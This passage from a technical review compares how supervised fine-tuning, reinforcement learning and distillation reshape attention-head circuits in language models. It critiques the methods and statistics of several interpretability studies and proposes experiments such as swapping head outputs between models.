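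If RL started from the finished SFT model, it cannot have preserved heads that SFT had already removed. The SFT circuit has about 154 of the base circuit's heads and the RL circuit has about 202, so at least 48 heads must have left the circuit during SFT and returned during RL. That would be a more surprising result, but it would tell us little about how RL affects a model that has not had SFT on the same questions. A third possibility is that RL started from an early SFT checkpoint that had lost fewer heads. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found little difference between the methods while scores on the new task were still low, so RL might have had few heads to restore.

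The starting point also matters for the KL divergence, which Rojas Nunez and colleagues define as the average divergence from the base model on the benchmarks for forgetting. In their discussion, they write that it was larger for the RL model, but they give no values. In their conclusion, however, they describe RL as staying closer to the pretrained model. If RL started from the SFT model, a larger divergence would not be surprising, because RL further changed outputs that SFT had already changed. If it started from the base model, the result is more puzzling, because Shenfeld and colleagues found the opposite in a very similar experiment.

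Shenfeld and colleagues used the same model, the chemistry part of the same collection, the same six benchmarks, and Dr.GRPO with the same group size and no KL penalty. They started RL from the base model and found that KL divergence, measured on the new task, was smaller for RL than for SFT. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because a model can stay close to its base on chemistry questions and move further from it on other prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that the divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets.

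They also provide independent evidence that RL changes the model's internals less than SFT does. They ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through the base model and the trained models, and checked whether paragraphs with similar internal representations in the base model also had similar representations in each trained model. Agreement with the base model was 0.94 for the RL model and 0.56 for the SFT model, where 1 means full agreement. The two trained models had reached similar accuracy on the new task, so the RL model did not score higher merely because it had learned less.

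That control matters because Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that SFT learned the new task faster and that RL sometimes learned it less well. A model that has learned less may keep more of its circuit for that reason alone. They did compare the methods at several levels of performance on the new task, and RL's advantage was 15.8 points at the highest level.

The result from Shenfeld and colleagues makes it more plausible that starting RL from the base model would preserve more of the circuit, but it cannot confirm the head counts. Rotating the whole residual stream would not change the similarity between the model's representations of paragraphs, and neither would many changes in which heads perform the task. SFT could also change how a model represents Wikipedia paragraphs without changing how it answers chemistry questions.

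### Did SFT create specialist heads?

Rojas Nunez and colleagues also measured each head's importance in two ways. A head's necessity is the fall in the log-probability of the right answer when they disrupt that head. Its sufficiency is how much of the model's behaviour remains when they keep only that head. In the SFT model, they found a tight cluster of heads, which they call "critical specialists", that scored high on both measures. In the RL model, importance was spread more evenly, much as in the base model. They conclude that SFT concentrates the new task in a few heads, while RL distributes it over many.

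The difference in necessity may partly reflect how confident the models are. Suppose there are four possible answers, and disrupting a head reduces the model to guessing, with a probability of 0.25 for the right one. The log-probability of the right answer falls by 1.28 if the model had given it a probability of 0.9, but by only 0.47 if the model had given it 0.4. The same head would look nearly three times as necessary in the more confident model. SFT learned the task faster, so it may well have produced a more confident model. Dividing each fall by the largest fall possible would correct for this. But confidence would not explain why only some heads stand out.

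Backup heads could also explain the low necessity scores in the RL model. Disrupting heads in pairs or larger groups would help reveal them, because disrupting a head together with its backup would do much more damage than disrupting each separately.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues tested whether training mainly altered the heads that had been most necessary. For each head, they compared its necessity with the change in its mask value from the base model to the trained one. The correlation was −0.125 for SFT ($p$ = 0.12) and 0.022 for RL. They conclude that neither method targeted the important heads.

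The $p$-value suggests that this test left out a large part of the circuit. A correlation of −0.125 has a $p$-value of 0.12 if the sample contains about 155 heads, but the base circuit has 297. About 154 heads are in both the base and the SFT circuits, so the test may have covered only the heads that stayed in the circuit after SFT. If so, it couldn't show whether SFT tended to remove important heads or unimportant ones.

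The paper's measure of vulnerability has a related weakness. A head counts as vulnerable if its mask value is lower after SFT than after RL by more than a set margin. Because the masks vary, some heads would meet this definition even if the two models came from identical training. The count would be more informative alongside the number of heads whose mask value is lower after RL than after SFT by the same margin.

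### Four pairs of published models

Zhang and colleagues used four pairs of models that others had trained. In each pair, the earlier model had been through SFT or distillation, and the later one was that model after further training.

The further training used GRPO in two pairs, PPO in one, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) in the fourth. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of answers, whereas GRPO and PPO keep sampling new ones from the model as it changes.

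Zhang and colleagues needed a loss that works for open-ended solutions. They let each model write its own solution, then measured how improbable the model found the tokens it had just written:

$$L_{\text{trunc}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(s_t\mid q,s_{<t})$$

Here $s_t$ is token number $t$ of the model's own answer to question $q$. Zhang and colleagues call this loss self-entropy. It is the SFT loss with the model's answer in place of the example, but they use it only to compute gradients and never train on it. To save memory, they stop after the first $T$ tokens, where $T$ is the average answer length multiplied by a factor $\alpha$ of 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. If answers averaged 300 tokens, $T$ would range from 9 to 150.

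They drew 100 questions for each setting, using only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly and with answers of roughly similar length. This leaves out questions that only the later model could solve.

The nodes in their graph are whole attention blocks and whole MLPs. A model with 32 layers has only about 2,000 connections at this scale, and all the heads in a layer count as one unit. For a connection that carries output $O$ into a later input $H$, the score is

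$$I=-\langle\nabla_H L_{\text{trunc}},\,O\rangle$$

which estimates how much the loss would rise if $O$ were removed from $H$. This is edge attribution patching with zero in place of a corrupted prompt, and without integrated gradients. It therefore has the drawbacks of both zero ablation and a gradient taken at a single point.

### What do the three measures capture?

Zhang and colleagues reduce the scores to three numbers. Activation intensity is the average absolute score. Information complexity is the entropy of a histogram of the absolute scores, which is higher when the scores are spread over more bins. Distribution kurtosis measures how far a few extreme scores stand out from the rest. They calculate kurtosis for each question and average the results.

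Here are their figures for MATH at the longest setting available for each pair. For two pairs, the computation ran out of memory at longer settings.

| Pair | $\alpha$ | Intensity (× 0.0001) | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, before and after GRPO | 0.5 | 5.64 → 6.02 | 0.27 → 0.29 | 303 → 189 |
| Mistral, before and after PPO | 0.5 | 3.58 → 4.05 | 0.05 → 0.32 | 285 → 220 |
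| Distilled Qwen, before and after GRPO | 0.1 | 4.51 → 5.59 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 1,270 → 920 |
| Qwen2.5, before and after DPO | 0.3 | 4.39 → 4.21 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 849 → 761 |

In Mistral, intensity rose by 13% and kurtosis fell by 23%, from 285 to 220. If a small set of connections had equal scores and the rest scored zero, this fall would correspond to an increase in active connections from about one in 290 to about one in 225. So importance became somewhat less concentrated, but a few connections still dominated after RL.

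Kurtosis is the most informative of the three because it describes how importance is distributed, regardless of how large the scores are overall.

Intensity is harder to interpret because it depends on the probability the model assigns to its own tokens. The gradient of a token's loss with respect to its logit is the token's probability minus 1, so it is −0.1 at a probability of 0.9 and −0.01 at 0.99. A model that assigns higher probabilities would therefore have much lower scores even if it used the same connections. The Mistral SFT model seems to show this effect. On MATH, its intensity was over 700 times as high at $\alpha=0.1$ as at $\alpha=0.03$, probably because it begins its solutions with stock phrases to which it assigns probabilities near 1. A rise in intensity after RL could mean that signals became stronger, or that the model assigned lower probabilities to its tokens. Scoring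 both models on the same text and reporting the loss alongside the intensity would help distinguish these explanations.

One extreme score can change the entropy dramatically. Suppose 99 scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and one score is 100. A histogram with ten bins of equal width would put those 99 scores in the first bin, and the entropy would be about 0.06. Without the extreme score, the bins would divide the range from 0 to 1, and the entropy would be about 2.3. The sevenfold rise in Mistral's entropy may have a similar cause, since Zhang and colleagues pool the scores from all questions into one histogram.

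Most of the results for GRPO and PPO agree. In the 30 comparisons for each measure across the three pairs of models, intensity rose in 26, entropy rose in 24 and kurtosis fell in 27. The exceptions become rarer as more of the answer is included, which is reassuring. For example, after PPO, Mistral had lower entropy and higher kurtosis on all three sets of problems at the short setting of $\alpha=0.03$. DeepSeek-Math's intensity on College Math fell at three of the four settings and rose only at the longest. However, the 30 comparisons are far from independent because they reuse the same three pairs of models.

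There is also no comparison with more SFT. RL gave the models additional training, and perhaps any further training on mathematics would have strengthened their connections. A third version of each model, trained by SFT on the same additional problems, would show how much of the change is specific to RL.

### DPO and the temperature test

The DPO pair is the study's closest match to such a comparison. Its intensity rose in only three of 11 comparisons and its entropy in six. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to DPO's more static set of answers. They think a model that keeps sampling new answers has to use previously inactive connections, and that a DPO model has less need to.

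DPO lowered kurtosis in all 11 comparisons, so a less concentrated distribution is not specific to RL with fresh samples. DPO also raised accuracy on MATH by 6.9 percentage points, more than GRPO did in DeepSeek-Math (6.4 points) or PPO in Mistral (3.5), so higher intensity is evidently not required to improve at mathematics. Only one pair used DPO, however, so its results may reflect the particular Qwen2.5 model and data as much as the method.

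Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether the internal changes cause the improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO, sampling answers at a temperature of 0.6 in one run and 1.0 in the other. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher temperature gives more varied answers. For example, if the only two possible tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the more likely one has a probability of 0.84 at a temperature of 0.6 and 0.73 at 1.0.

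At the lower temperature, intensity and entropy reached higher peaks, and kurtosis fell further. Accuracy reached 51.2%, compared with about 36.5% at the higher temperature. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their claim that stronger and more diverse connections help produce the performance gain.

The experiment can't establish that the changes in the connections caused the changes in accuracy. Changing the temperature changes which answers the model learns from, and this can affect the connections and the accuracy separately. If training worked badly at the higher temperature, less would change inside the model and the score would improve less, whether or not one caused the other. A direct test would change the strength of the connections in a trained model and measure its accuracy. The experiment also had only one run at each temperature, so the difference may be partly due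 to the seed.

The result also fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' account of why RL changes the connections. If sampling a wider range of answers brings inactive connections into use, the higher temperature should have had the larger effect. They respond that the samples at that temperature were too noisy to learn from. That may be right, but then the variety of the answers is not enough to predict how the connections will change.

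### Does RL spread computation or add only a few heads?

Park and colleagues found that GRPO added fewer heads to a mathematics model's circuit than SFT did. The three studies measured different things, so this finding does not necessarily conflict with the idea that RL spreads computation more widely.

| Claim | What the researchers measured | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO adds few heads (Park and colleagues) | heads with a connection above a threshold | the base model |
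| RL keeps importance distributed over many heads (Rojas Nunez and colleagues) | the effect of disrupting or keeping single heads | the base and SFT models |
| RL makes importance less concentrated (Zhang and colleagues) | scores of connections between whole attention blocks and MLPs | the SFT or distilled model before RL |

RL can spread importance across heads without adding any to the circuit. Suppose four heads have importance scores of 8, 2, 2 and 2, and RL changes these to 5, 4, 4 and 4. The average rises from 3.5 to 4.25 and the scores become more even, as Zhang and colleagues found for connections. If the circuit includes every head that scores above 1, all four heads were in it from the start, but if the threshold is 3, RL has added three of them. Whether RL appears to keep the original circuit or add heads to it can therefore depend on the threshold the researcher chooses.

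The studies' findings about SFT are harder to reconcile. Park and colleagues found that SFT added heads to the circuit, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that it shrank the circuit from 297 heads to 265. The models and tasks differ, but the methods for finding circuits could also produce this disagreement. DBM applies a penalty for every head it includes. If SFT makes a few heads so effective that they can change the answer almost by themselves, including more heads adds too little to offset the penalty, and the DBM circuit shrinks. If SFT also slightly raises the scores of many other heads, more of them pass a fixed threshold, and a circuit found with Park and colleagues' method grows. Applying both methods to the same SFT model would test this explanation.

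The results for RL agree better, but how well depends on which model Rojas Nunez and colleagues started RL from. If they started from the SFT model, both they and Zhang and colleagues found that adding RL after SFT makes importance less concentrated. If they started from the base model, RL may have left importance distributed much as before, while SFT concentrated it in a few heads. Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with this too, because RL could have reversed a concentration that SFT had caused. They assume SFT has this effect but took no measurements from before SFT. Measuring kurtosis in one model before SFT, after SFT and after RL would show whether RL spreads importance more evenly than it was originally or only restores the original distribution.

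## What does overlap in the early layers show about shared mechanisms?

Some of the attention heads that Park and colleagues count as emergent in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B appear under both SFT and GRPO, and the known examples are all in the first six of the model's 28 layers. This could mean the two methods build the same early stage of a mechanism, even if they differ later. But two models can share a head but use it differently, and the experiments on this model don't show what these heads do.

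### Which heads appear in more than one list?

Park and colleagues name five emergent heads for each trained version of the model and give the total for each.

| Trained model | Emergent heads in total | The five named |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on OpenR1-Math-220k | 34 | L0H8, L3H3, L5H1, L7H3, L11H3 |
| GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k | 19 | L0H8, L5H1, L7H1, L11H8, L18H11 |
| GRPO on GSM8K | 20 | L0H8, L3H3, L5H1, L7H2, L21H2 |
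| Distilled by DeepSeek | 32 | L5H0, L5H2, L5H4, L6H10, L7H7 |

L0H8 and L5H1 emerged under SFT and in both GRPO runs. L3H3 emerged under SFT and under GRPO on GSM8K. The five heads named for the distilled model are at similar depths but match none of the others. Most of the emergent heads are unnamed, so the true overlaps may be larger.

The base circuit contains 56 of the model's 336 heads, so 280 others could emerge. By the chance formula, random sets of 34 and 19 of these heads would share 2.3 on average, and at least two about 70% of the time. Random sets of 34 and 20 would share at least three about 45% of the time. The known overlaps between SFT and each GRPO run are therefore consistent with chance. If the full lists for SFT and GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k shared six or more heads, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since random sets would overlap that much less than 2% of the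 time.

The same two heads are less likely to appear in all three lists by chance. Random sets of 34, 19 and 20 heads would all share at least two heads only about 1% of the time. This figure is only right if the two GRPO runs are independent, but two runs of the same method on the same model would probably share some heads anyway. If the GRPO runs had ten heads in common, a random SFT set would include at least two of the ten about a third of the time.

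The named heads are probably not a random selection either. Even if all 19 GRPO heads were among the 34 SFT heads, five heads drawn at random from each set would include two or more in common only about 15% of the time. Park and colleagues also place most of the SFT heads in the middle and late layers, yet four of the five they name are in the first eight layers, and the other is in layer 11. They may have named the heads that were active at the most checkpoints, but they don't explain the choice. The overlap of two in five among the named heads is therefore not a reliable estimate of the overlap among all the heads.

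Park and colleagues also mapped all the emergent heads, and some GRPO heads on the map belong to the SFT and distillation sets too. The map pools circuits from two contests, two training sets and many checkpoints, so a count of shared heads taken from it would need its own estimate of the overlap expected by chance.

Because the overlap is at chance level, the number of shared heads is no evidence that the two methods converge. L0H8 and L5H1 could still be important, and they might do the same job in both models, but researchers would have to study the heads themselves to show this.

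### From a shared head to a shared mechanism

For the shared head L5H1 to imply a shared mechanism, it would have to compute the same thing in the SFT and GRPO models, and its output would have to serve the same purpose in solving a problem. Enough of the surrounding circuit would also have to match, since two different mechanisms could begin alike.

There is some reason to believe the claim about computation. If both models started from the same weights, both versions of L5H1 are adjustments of one original head, and unless training changed it a great deal, they will still attend to similar positions and write similar vectors. But that similarity would come from pretraining, so it would not show that SFT and GRPO had taught the head the same thing.

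The architecture also limits what L0H8 can compute. Layer 0 receives only the token embeddings, so its heads can respond to which tokens are in the text and where they are, but not to intermediate results the model has computed. L0H8 may supply information that mathematical reasoning needs, but it can't carry out a later step of the reasoning by itself. Any two models must process the question's tokens, so both could use L0H8 even if they solve the problem in quite different ways.

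A head can perform the same computation in two models but serve a different purpose in each. Suppose L5H1 marks every number that follows an equals sign. One model might use the mark to carry an intermediate result into the next line, and the other might use it to determine when to stop and state the answer. L5H1 would write the same vectors in both models, but different later heads would read them.

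The claim about the surrounding circuit has the least support. Park and colleagues report little overlap between the final set of GRPO heads and the SFT heads in the middle and late layers. If the models do share an early stage, they may still process its output differently, so the shared early heads would be compatible with SFT and GRPO producing different mechanisms.

The lists could also overlap for reasons unrelated to mathematics. For example, Park and colleagues compare every trained model with the same base circuit, so a head that narrowly misses the base circuit because of noise can count as emergent in each trained model. Suppose ten heads are so close to the threshold that each has a 50% chance of entering any circuit. About five would miss the base circuit. Each of those would have a 25% chance of entering both the SFT circuit and a given GRPO circuit, so the two lists would share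 1.25 heads on average even if training had changed nothing. Repeating circuit discovery on the base model would show whether L0H8 and L5H1 are usually absent from its circuit.

The overlap could also come from a shared format. The GRPO system prompt included an instruction to reason in an internal monologue, enclosed in markers, before answering. The SFT model's sample answers open with the same kind of marker, and Park and colleagues describe the clean prompts for reasoning models as text that comes right after it. An early head that responds to the marker could be in both trained circuits but not in the base circuit, because the base model's clean prompts have no marker.

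The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Both sample answers from the GRPO model at step 2,500 lack the marker, so that model may not have adopted the format. But the prompts used to find its circuit could still have included the marker. In the Llama experiments, the example prompt for trained models has the marker followed by numbered steps, which combines the SFT model's format with a style closer to the GRPO model's. Removing the marker from the prompts and finding the circuits again would be a simple way to test the explanation.

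L0H8 and L5H1 may also be general-purpose heads, like the three that Li and Subramani found in all six of their circuits for Llama-3.2-3B. Removing heads from a trivia circuit ruined the distilled 1.5B model's mathematics scores, so a model of this size can depend on heads that are not specific to mathematics. If L0H8 and L5H1 were also in the trivia circuit, we would learn little about how either SFT or GRPO teaches mathematics from finding these heads under both methods.

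### Shared heads in GPT-2 Medium

Researchers have also tested whether shared heads do the same job, though in a different setting. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each. One was indirect object identification (IOI), the task with Mary and John. The other was Colored Objects, in which the model might be told about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asked for the colour of the pencil.

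Path patching, working backwards from the answer, showed that heads in the first half of the model detect that a word has occurred before in both tasks. On IOI, "inhibition heads" then use the repetition to reduce the attention that later "mover heads" give to the repeated name. On Colored Objects, "content gatherer heads" collect information about the object in the question, which directs the mover heads' attention. In both tasks, the mover heads copy the word they attend to into the output.

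The IOI circuit has 29 heads and the Colored Objects circuit has 28. They share 25 of the 32 heads found in either circuit, a Jaccard overlap of 78%. Random sets of the same sizes would share only about two. The four heads found only in the IOI circuit are three inhibition heads and a "negative mover head", which lowers the probability of the word it attends to. The three found only in the Colored Objects circuit are content gatherer heads.

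Merullo and colleagues also examined what the mover heads attend to and what they write, because even such a large overlap doesn't prove that the shared heads do the same job. On both tasks, the more these heads attended to a candidate word, the more they raised its logit.

Merullo and colleagues then used the IOI circuit to predict how the model would respond to an intervention on the Colored Objects task. The model was right only 49.6% of the time on this task, although it always chose one of the three colours in the question. They forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. If the inhibition heads could affect the mover heads as they do on IOI, the mover heads should have attended less to those colours.

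The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, and accuracy rose to 93.7%.

The rise in accuracy is not strong evidence by itself. The experimenters had to know the right answer to choose which colours to suppress, and the negative mover head directly lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours would help whether or not the tasks shared a mechanism. But intervening on the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5% and changed the mover heads' attention as expected from the IOI circuit, which is good evidence that the connection between the two groups of heads works in both tasks.

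The inhibition heads also show why being active in two tasks does not establish a shared mechanism, since they responded to relevant words in both tasks but helped with only one. On Colored Objects without the intervention, they spread their attention over all the colour words, including the right one. Replacing their output with output from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1–3%.

Merullo and colleagues also studied a task in which the model must complete a year so that it comes after an earlier one. Its circuit had 18 components, of which three were also in the IOI circuit and four in the Colored Objects circuit. Three induction heads, L6H15, L7H2 and L9H9, appeared in all three circuits. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. The MLPs did most of the number comparison in the year task but had almost no role in the other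 two. The circuits therefore shared three heads in the first half of the model even though they solved their tasks in very different ways. Similarly, the SFT and GRPO circuits could share L0H8 and L5H1 even if the rest of their mechanisms differ.

Merullo and colleagues compared tasks within one model, so each shared head had the same weights for both tasks. But SFT and GRPO may have changed the weights of L5H1 in different ways, so researchers would also have to check that it still computes the same thing in both models.

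### Can early layers diverge?

Evidence from another task suggests that SFT and GRPO can affect the earliest layers differently. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on multiple-choice factual questions, each in 12 languages, to get the same answer in every language. The models were OLMo-2-1124-7B, which was trained mostly on English text, and Qwen-2.5-7B, which is stronger in other languages.

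In some respects, this is a cleaner comparison than the one in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. SFT and GRPO started separately from the same base model, used the same questions, and trained equally small sets of added weights with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The learning rate for SFT was only twice that for GRPO. But the GRPO reward included a bonus for answering correctly in all 12 languages, while SFT had no such incentive. The bonus could have changed how the model handles different languages, so the results may not apply to GRPO with an ordinary reward.

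von Rad and colleagues scored every head for its importance to each language with a method called LAHIS, then checked which layers contained the most important heads. In the OLMo base model, layer 0 contained up to 50% of a language's important heads. After SFT the highest share was about 40%, and after GRPO it was about 20%, with the rest spread more widely over layers 0 to 10. If a language had 20 important heads, these shares would put ten of them in layer 0 of the base model, eight in layer 0 of the SFT model and four in layer 0 of the GRPO model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, GRPO also reduced the concentration in the earliest layers.

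More of a language's important heads changed under GRPO (70–85%) than under SFT (45–75%). Rojas Nunez and colleagues found the opposite for circuits on science questions, where RL kept more of the base model's heads than SFT did. The two studies measured different things, since a head can be important to processing Swahili without being in the circuit that selects an answer.

The SFT and GRPO models could have heads in common even though their layer-0 shares differ. In the example with 20 heads, all four of the GRPO model's layer-0 heads could be among the SFT model's eight. von Rad and colleagues also found that both methods mostly weakened existing language heads, especially in layer 0, and in a similar pattern. The methods may therefore have acted on many of the same heads but to different extents. Seeing both the similarity and the difference requires checking which heads the models have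 in common as well as comparing their layer-0 shares.

The study also counted MLP neurons in OLMo that respond mainly to one language. SFT left the number and depth of these neurons almost unchanged, even though it had changed many of the important heads. GRPO increased the number of English-specific neurons from 1,671 to 2,310 and shifted the language-specific neurons as a whole towards later layers. Researchers can therefore reach different conclusions about whether SFT changes a model's language processing, depending on whether they examine heads or neurons.

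LAHIS is a correlational measure, as von Rad and colleagues acknowledge. It can show that importance scores moved out of layer 0, but not that the model's answers now depend less on layer 0 or that the shift improved them. Ablating the important layer-0 heads in the base, SFT and GRPO models would test that dependence. If the scores reflect what the model uses, the ablation should do the least damage in the GRPO model.

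Layer 0 may have become more important in a different pair of models. Park and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made from it by distillation. They divided the residual stream into features with sparse autoencoders, which are trained dictionaries of directions in a model's activations. They treated each layer's attention block as one unit and its MLP as another. After distillation, attention in layer 0 had a much larger share of the estimated importance.

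This is weak evidence about early layers in general. The comparison includes no RL model, so the rise could be specific to distillation or could also happen under GRPO. A score for a whole attention block also can't show which heads account for the change.

The calculation adds another uncertainty, because Park and colleagues rescale the scores in each model to add up to a fixed total, but the two models have different feature dictionaries. Suppose attention scores 10 in both models, while the residual features score 90 with one dictionary and 40 with the other. Attention's share would rise from 10% to 20% even though its score hadn't changed. This would raise attention's share in every layer by the same factor, so it can't explain why layer 0 stands out. The text might be a better explanation, since attention in layer 0 reads the tokens directly, and a distilled model's answers begin with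 different words from the base model's.

The two results are also compatible, because von Rad and colleagues measured importance to particular languages, while Park and colleagues estimated influence on solutions to mathematics problems. The same layer could become less important for one and more important for the other.

### Swapping heads between the SFT and GRPO models

Ablation alone can't show that a head does the same job in two models, because similar drops in score don't imply similar functions. In a pilot on the distilled 1.5B model, Park and colleagues replaced the outputs of five emergent heads with their averages, and the AMC score fell from about 60 to about 50. Doing the same to five base-model heads lowered it by about as much.

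A simple first step would be to compare what L5H1 attends to and writes in the base, SFT and GRPO models on identical text. The base model is essential because it lets researchers compare the changes made by training as well as the outputs. Suppose the head's output, measured along two directions, is (10, 0) in the base model, (10, 1) after SFT and (10, −1) after GRPO. The SFT and GRPO outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means they point the same way, even though SFT and GRPO changed the output by equal amounts in opposite directions.

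Researchers could then run the GRPO model on a problem while overwriting the output of L5H1 with the output from the SFT model on the same text. If the head does the same job in both models, the GRPO model should continue to work. To interpret the result, they would also need to try the output from the base model and an average over many prompts. Here are some invented accuracy scores for the GRPO model:

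| Source of L5H1's output | Same change under SFT and GRPO | No important change from the base model | Different changes | Head not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO model | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| SFT model | 59 | 59 | 48 | 59 |
| Base model | 50 | 59 | 50 | 59 |
| Average over prompts | 45 | 45 | 45 | 59 |

Only the scores in the "same change" column would suggest that both methods had changed the head in interchangeable ways. Without testing the base model's output, researchers could not distinguish these scores from those of a head that had hardly changed since pretraining. They should also put the GRPO output into the SFT model, because the swap may work in only one direction.

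Swapping the weights would answer a slightly different question. An output from the SFT model depends on everything that model computed before L5H1, as well as on L5H1 itself. If researchers instead moved the weights of L5H1 into the GRPO model, the head would process the GRPO model's own inputs. A successful output swap and a failed weight swap would suggest that the two models arrive at the same result through different earlier steps. For L0H8, the two swaps should give nearly the same result as long as training has left the token embeddings alone. (In the Qwen2.5 models, neighbouring heads share some weights, so L5H1 would need its own copy to avoid changing the others.)

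Swapping a single head will probably have too small an effect to detect in an AIME score. Measuring the log-probability of correct solutions to several hundred problems would be more sensitive. Swapping L0H8, L3H3 and L5H1 together would also help, as would comparing the result with swaps of random heads from the same layers. If the random swaps worked just as well, the shared heads would be no more interchangeable than other early heads.

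A successful swap would not show what the rest of each model does with the head's output. To test this, researchers could corrupt the shared heads in both models and record which later heads change the most. If the same later heads changed the most in both models on mathematics problems, and a different set did on trivia questions, this would be good evidence that SFT and GRPO had produced a shared mechanism for mathematics. If the later heads differed between the models, the overlap would extend only to an early stage of the computation.

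## Do the methods build new mechanisms or reuse those from pretraining?

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied this question early and in detail, but only for SFT. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, they found a circuit in a base model, tested it in three fine-tuned versions, and moved activations between the models. They concluded that fine-tuning had improved the existing circuit without replacing it. Later studies mostly agree that much of the base model remains after both SFT and RL, but disagree about how much is new.

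### One circuit before and after fine-tuning

The base model was Llama-7B, released by Meta in 2023, which has 1,024 attention heads. Other developers had fine-tuned it on arithmetic to make Goat-7B and on conversations with users to make Vicuna-7B. Prakash and colleagues made a third version, FLoat-7B, by training all the weights on Goat-7B's data instead of using LoRA. None of the training was RL. In the entity-tracking task, a prompt places seven objects in seven lettered boxes and ends with, for example, "Box F contains the", and the model must name the object. Guessing among the seven objects gives 14% accuracy.

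Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B, counting a head once for each token position where it acts. Some heads collect information about the part of the list that mentions the queried box. "Position detectors" use this information to detect the object's place in the list, and "position transmitters" carry that position to the last token. "Value fetchers" then attend to the object at that position and copy it to the output. To check that the middle heads carry a position, Prakash and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from a second prompt. When the answer to the second prompt was the third object in its list, the model tended to name the third object in the original list.

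They then ran all four models with only these 72 heads intact, setting the other heads to their average outputs.

| Model | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama-7B's circuit only | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

In the two arithmetic models, the old circuit did better than the full Llama-7B. Random sets of the same size scored close to zero. But the test left every MLP intact, so some of the improvement may come from changes in them.

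Prakash and colleagues also replaced the outputs of chosen heads in Llama-7B with those from Goat-7B or FLoat-7B on the same prompt. Replacing the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B to the accuracy of the fine-tuned model. The base model could therefore use the fine-tuned heads' outputs, which it could not have done if training had changed how the models represent objects. This result is less informative about which step improved, because the value fetchers come last and their outputs include the benefit of every earlier improvement. Replacing the position transmitters' outputs also raised accuracy substantially, so at least part of the improvement came before the final step.

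This kind of swap could test whether a head does the same job in an SFT model and a GRPO model. *Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, a forum post, applied a similar method to a model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. Pasting another model's activations into 17 heads largely reversed the behaviour. The author chose the heads by a search and judged the result on only 30 to 36 questions, so the number 17 deserves little weight.

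Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 175 heads in Goat-7B, including 54 of the 72 heads (75%) in Llama-7B's circuit. Random sets of heads in the same four groups would share only about four. They took the larger circuit as a sign that fine-tuning had added components. But path patching only ranks heads, and the researchers chose how many to keep before pruning. They started with 90 for Llama-7B and 200 for Goat-7B, and this difference could explain much of the increase in circuit size.

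There is also evidence that the additional heads in Goat-7B's circuit were already useful before fine-tuning. When Prakash and colleagues ran that circuit in Llama-7B, it scored 77%, compared with 66% for Llama-7B's own smaller circuit. They suggest that Goat-7B's circuit scored higher because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer. But the smaller circuit leaves out most of the same heads, so some of the additional ones probably helped the base model too.

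Later studies found less of the base circuit intact. Rojas Nunez and colleagues' SFT model kept 52% of it, close to chance, and Park and colleagues' distilled model kept about two-thirds. One possible reason is that training changes a circuit more when it targets the task directly. Both studies examined the kind of problem their models had trained on, whereas Goat-7B trained on arithmetic and improved at entity tracking as a side effect.

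### From occasional to reliable success

A model may solve a problem once in ten attempts long before it solves it every time. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

At $p=0.1$, pass@1 is 10% and pass@32 is 97%. Raising $p$ to 0.6 would multiply pass@1 by six but add only three points to pass@32.

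*Ghost Heads Across Training*, listed by the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tracked circuits through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The stages were pretraining, mid-training (more next-token prediction, on selected text) and RL-Zero, which applies RL without SFT first. On arithmetic and two sets of mathematics problems, pass@32 levelled off during pretraining, while pass@1 remained much lower. RL-Zero then raised pass@1 and left pass@32 unchanged.

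The researchers measured how patching affected the model's most probable answer (greedy patching) and the probabilities of all its answers (distributional patching). The two measures can give different results. If the right answer has a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.31, a head that raises the first by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01 changes the top answer but hardly affects the distribution. The paper calls heads with a large greedy effect and almost no distributional effect "ghost heads". They were most common just after the training objective changed and became less common within each stage.

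During mid-training, patching effects became concentrated in a few heads on which both measures agreed. RL-Zero did not bring back the ghost heads or reorganise the circuits. The paper describes RL-Zero's effect as a diffuse shift across the whole model, and reports the same phenomenon in three model families.

A diffuse shift can have a large effect on accuracy. Suppose 1,000 heads each raise the logit of the right answer by 0.002 relative to a single alternative. Together they raise it by 2, enough to raise its probability from 12% to 50%. But undoing the change in any one head would lower that probability by only about 0.05 percentage points. A method that looks for important heads would find nothing new or pick out a few by chance.

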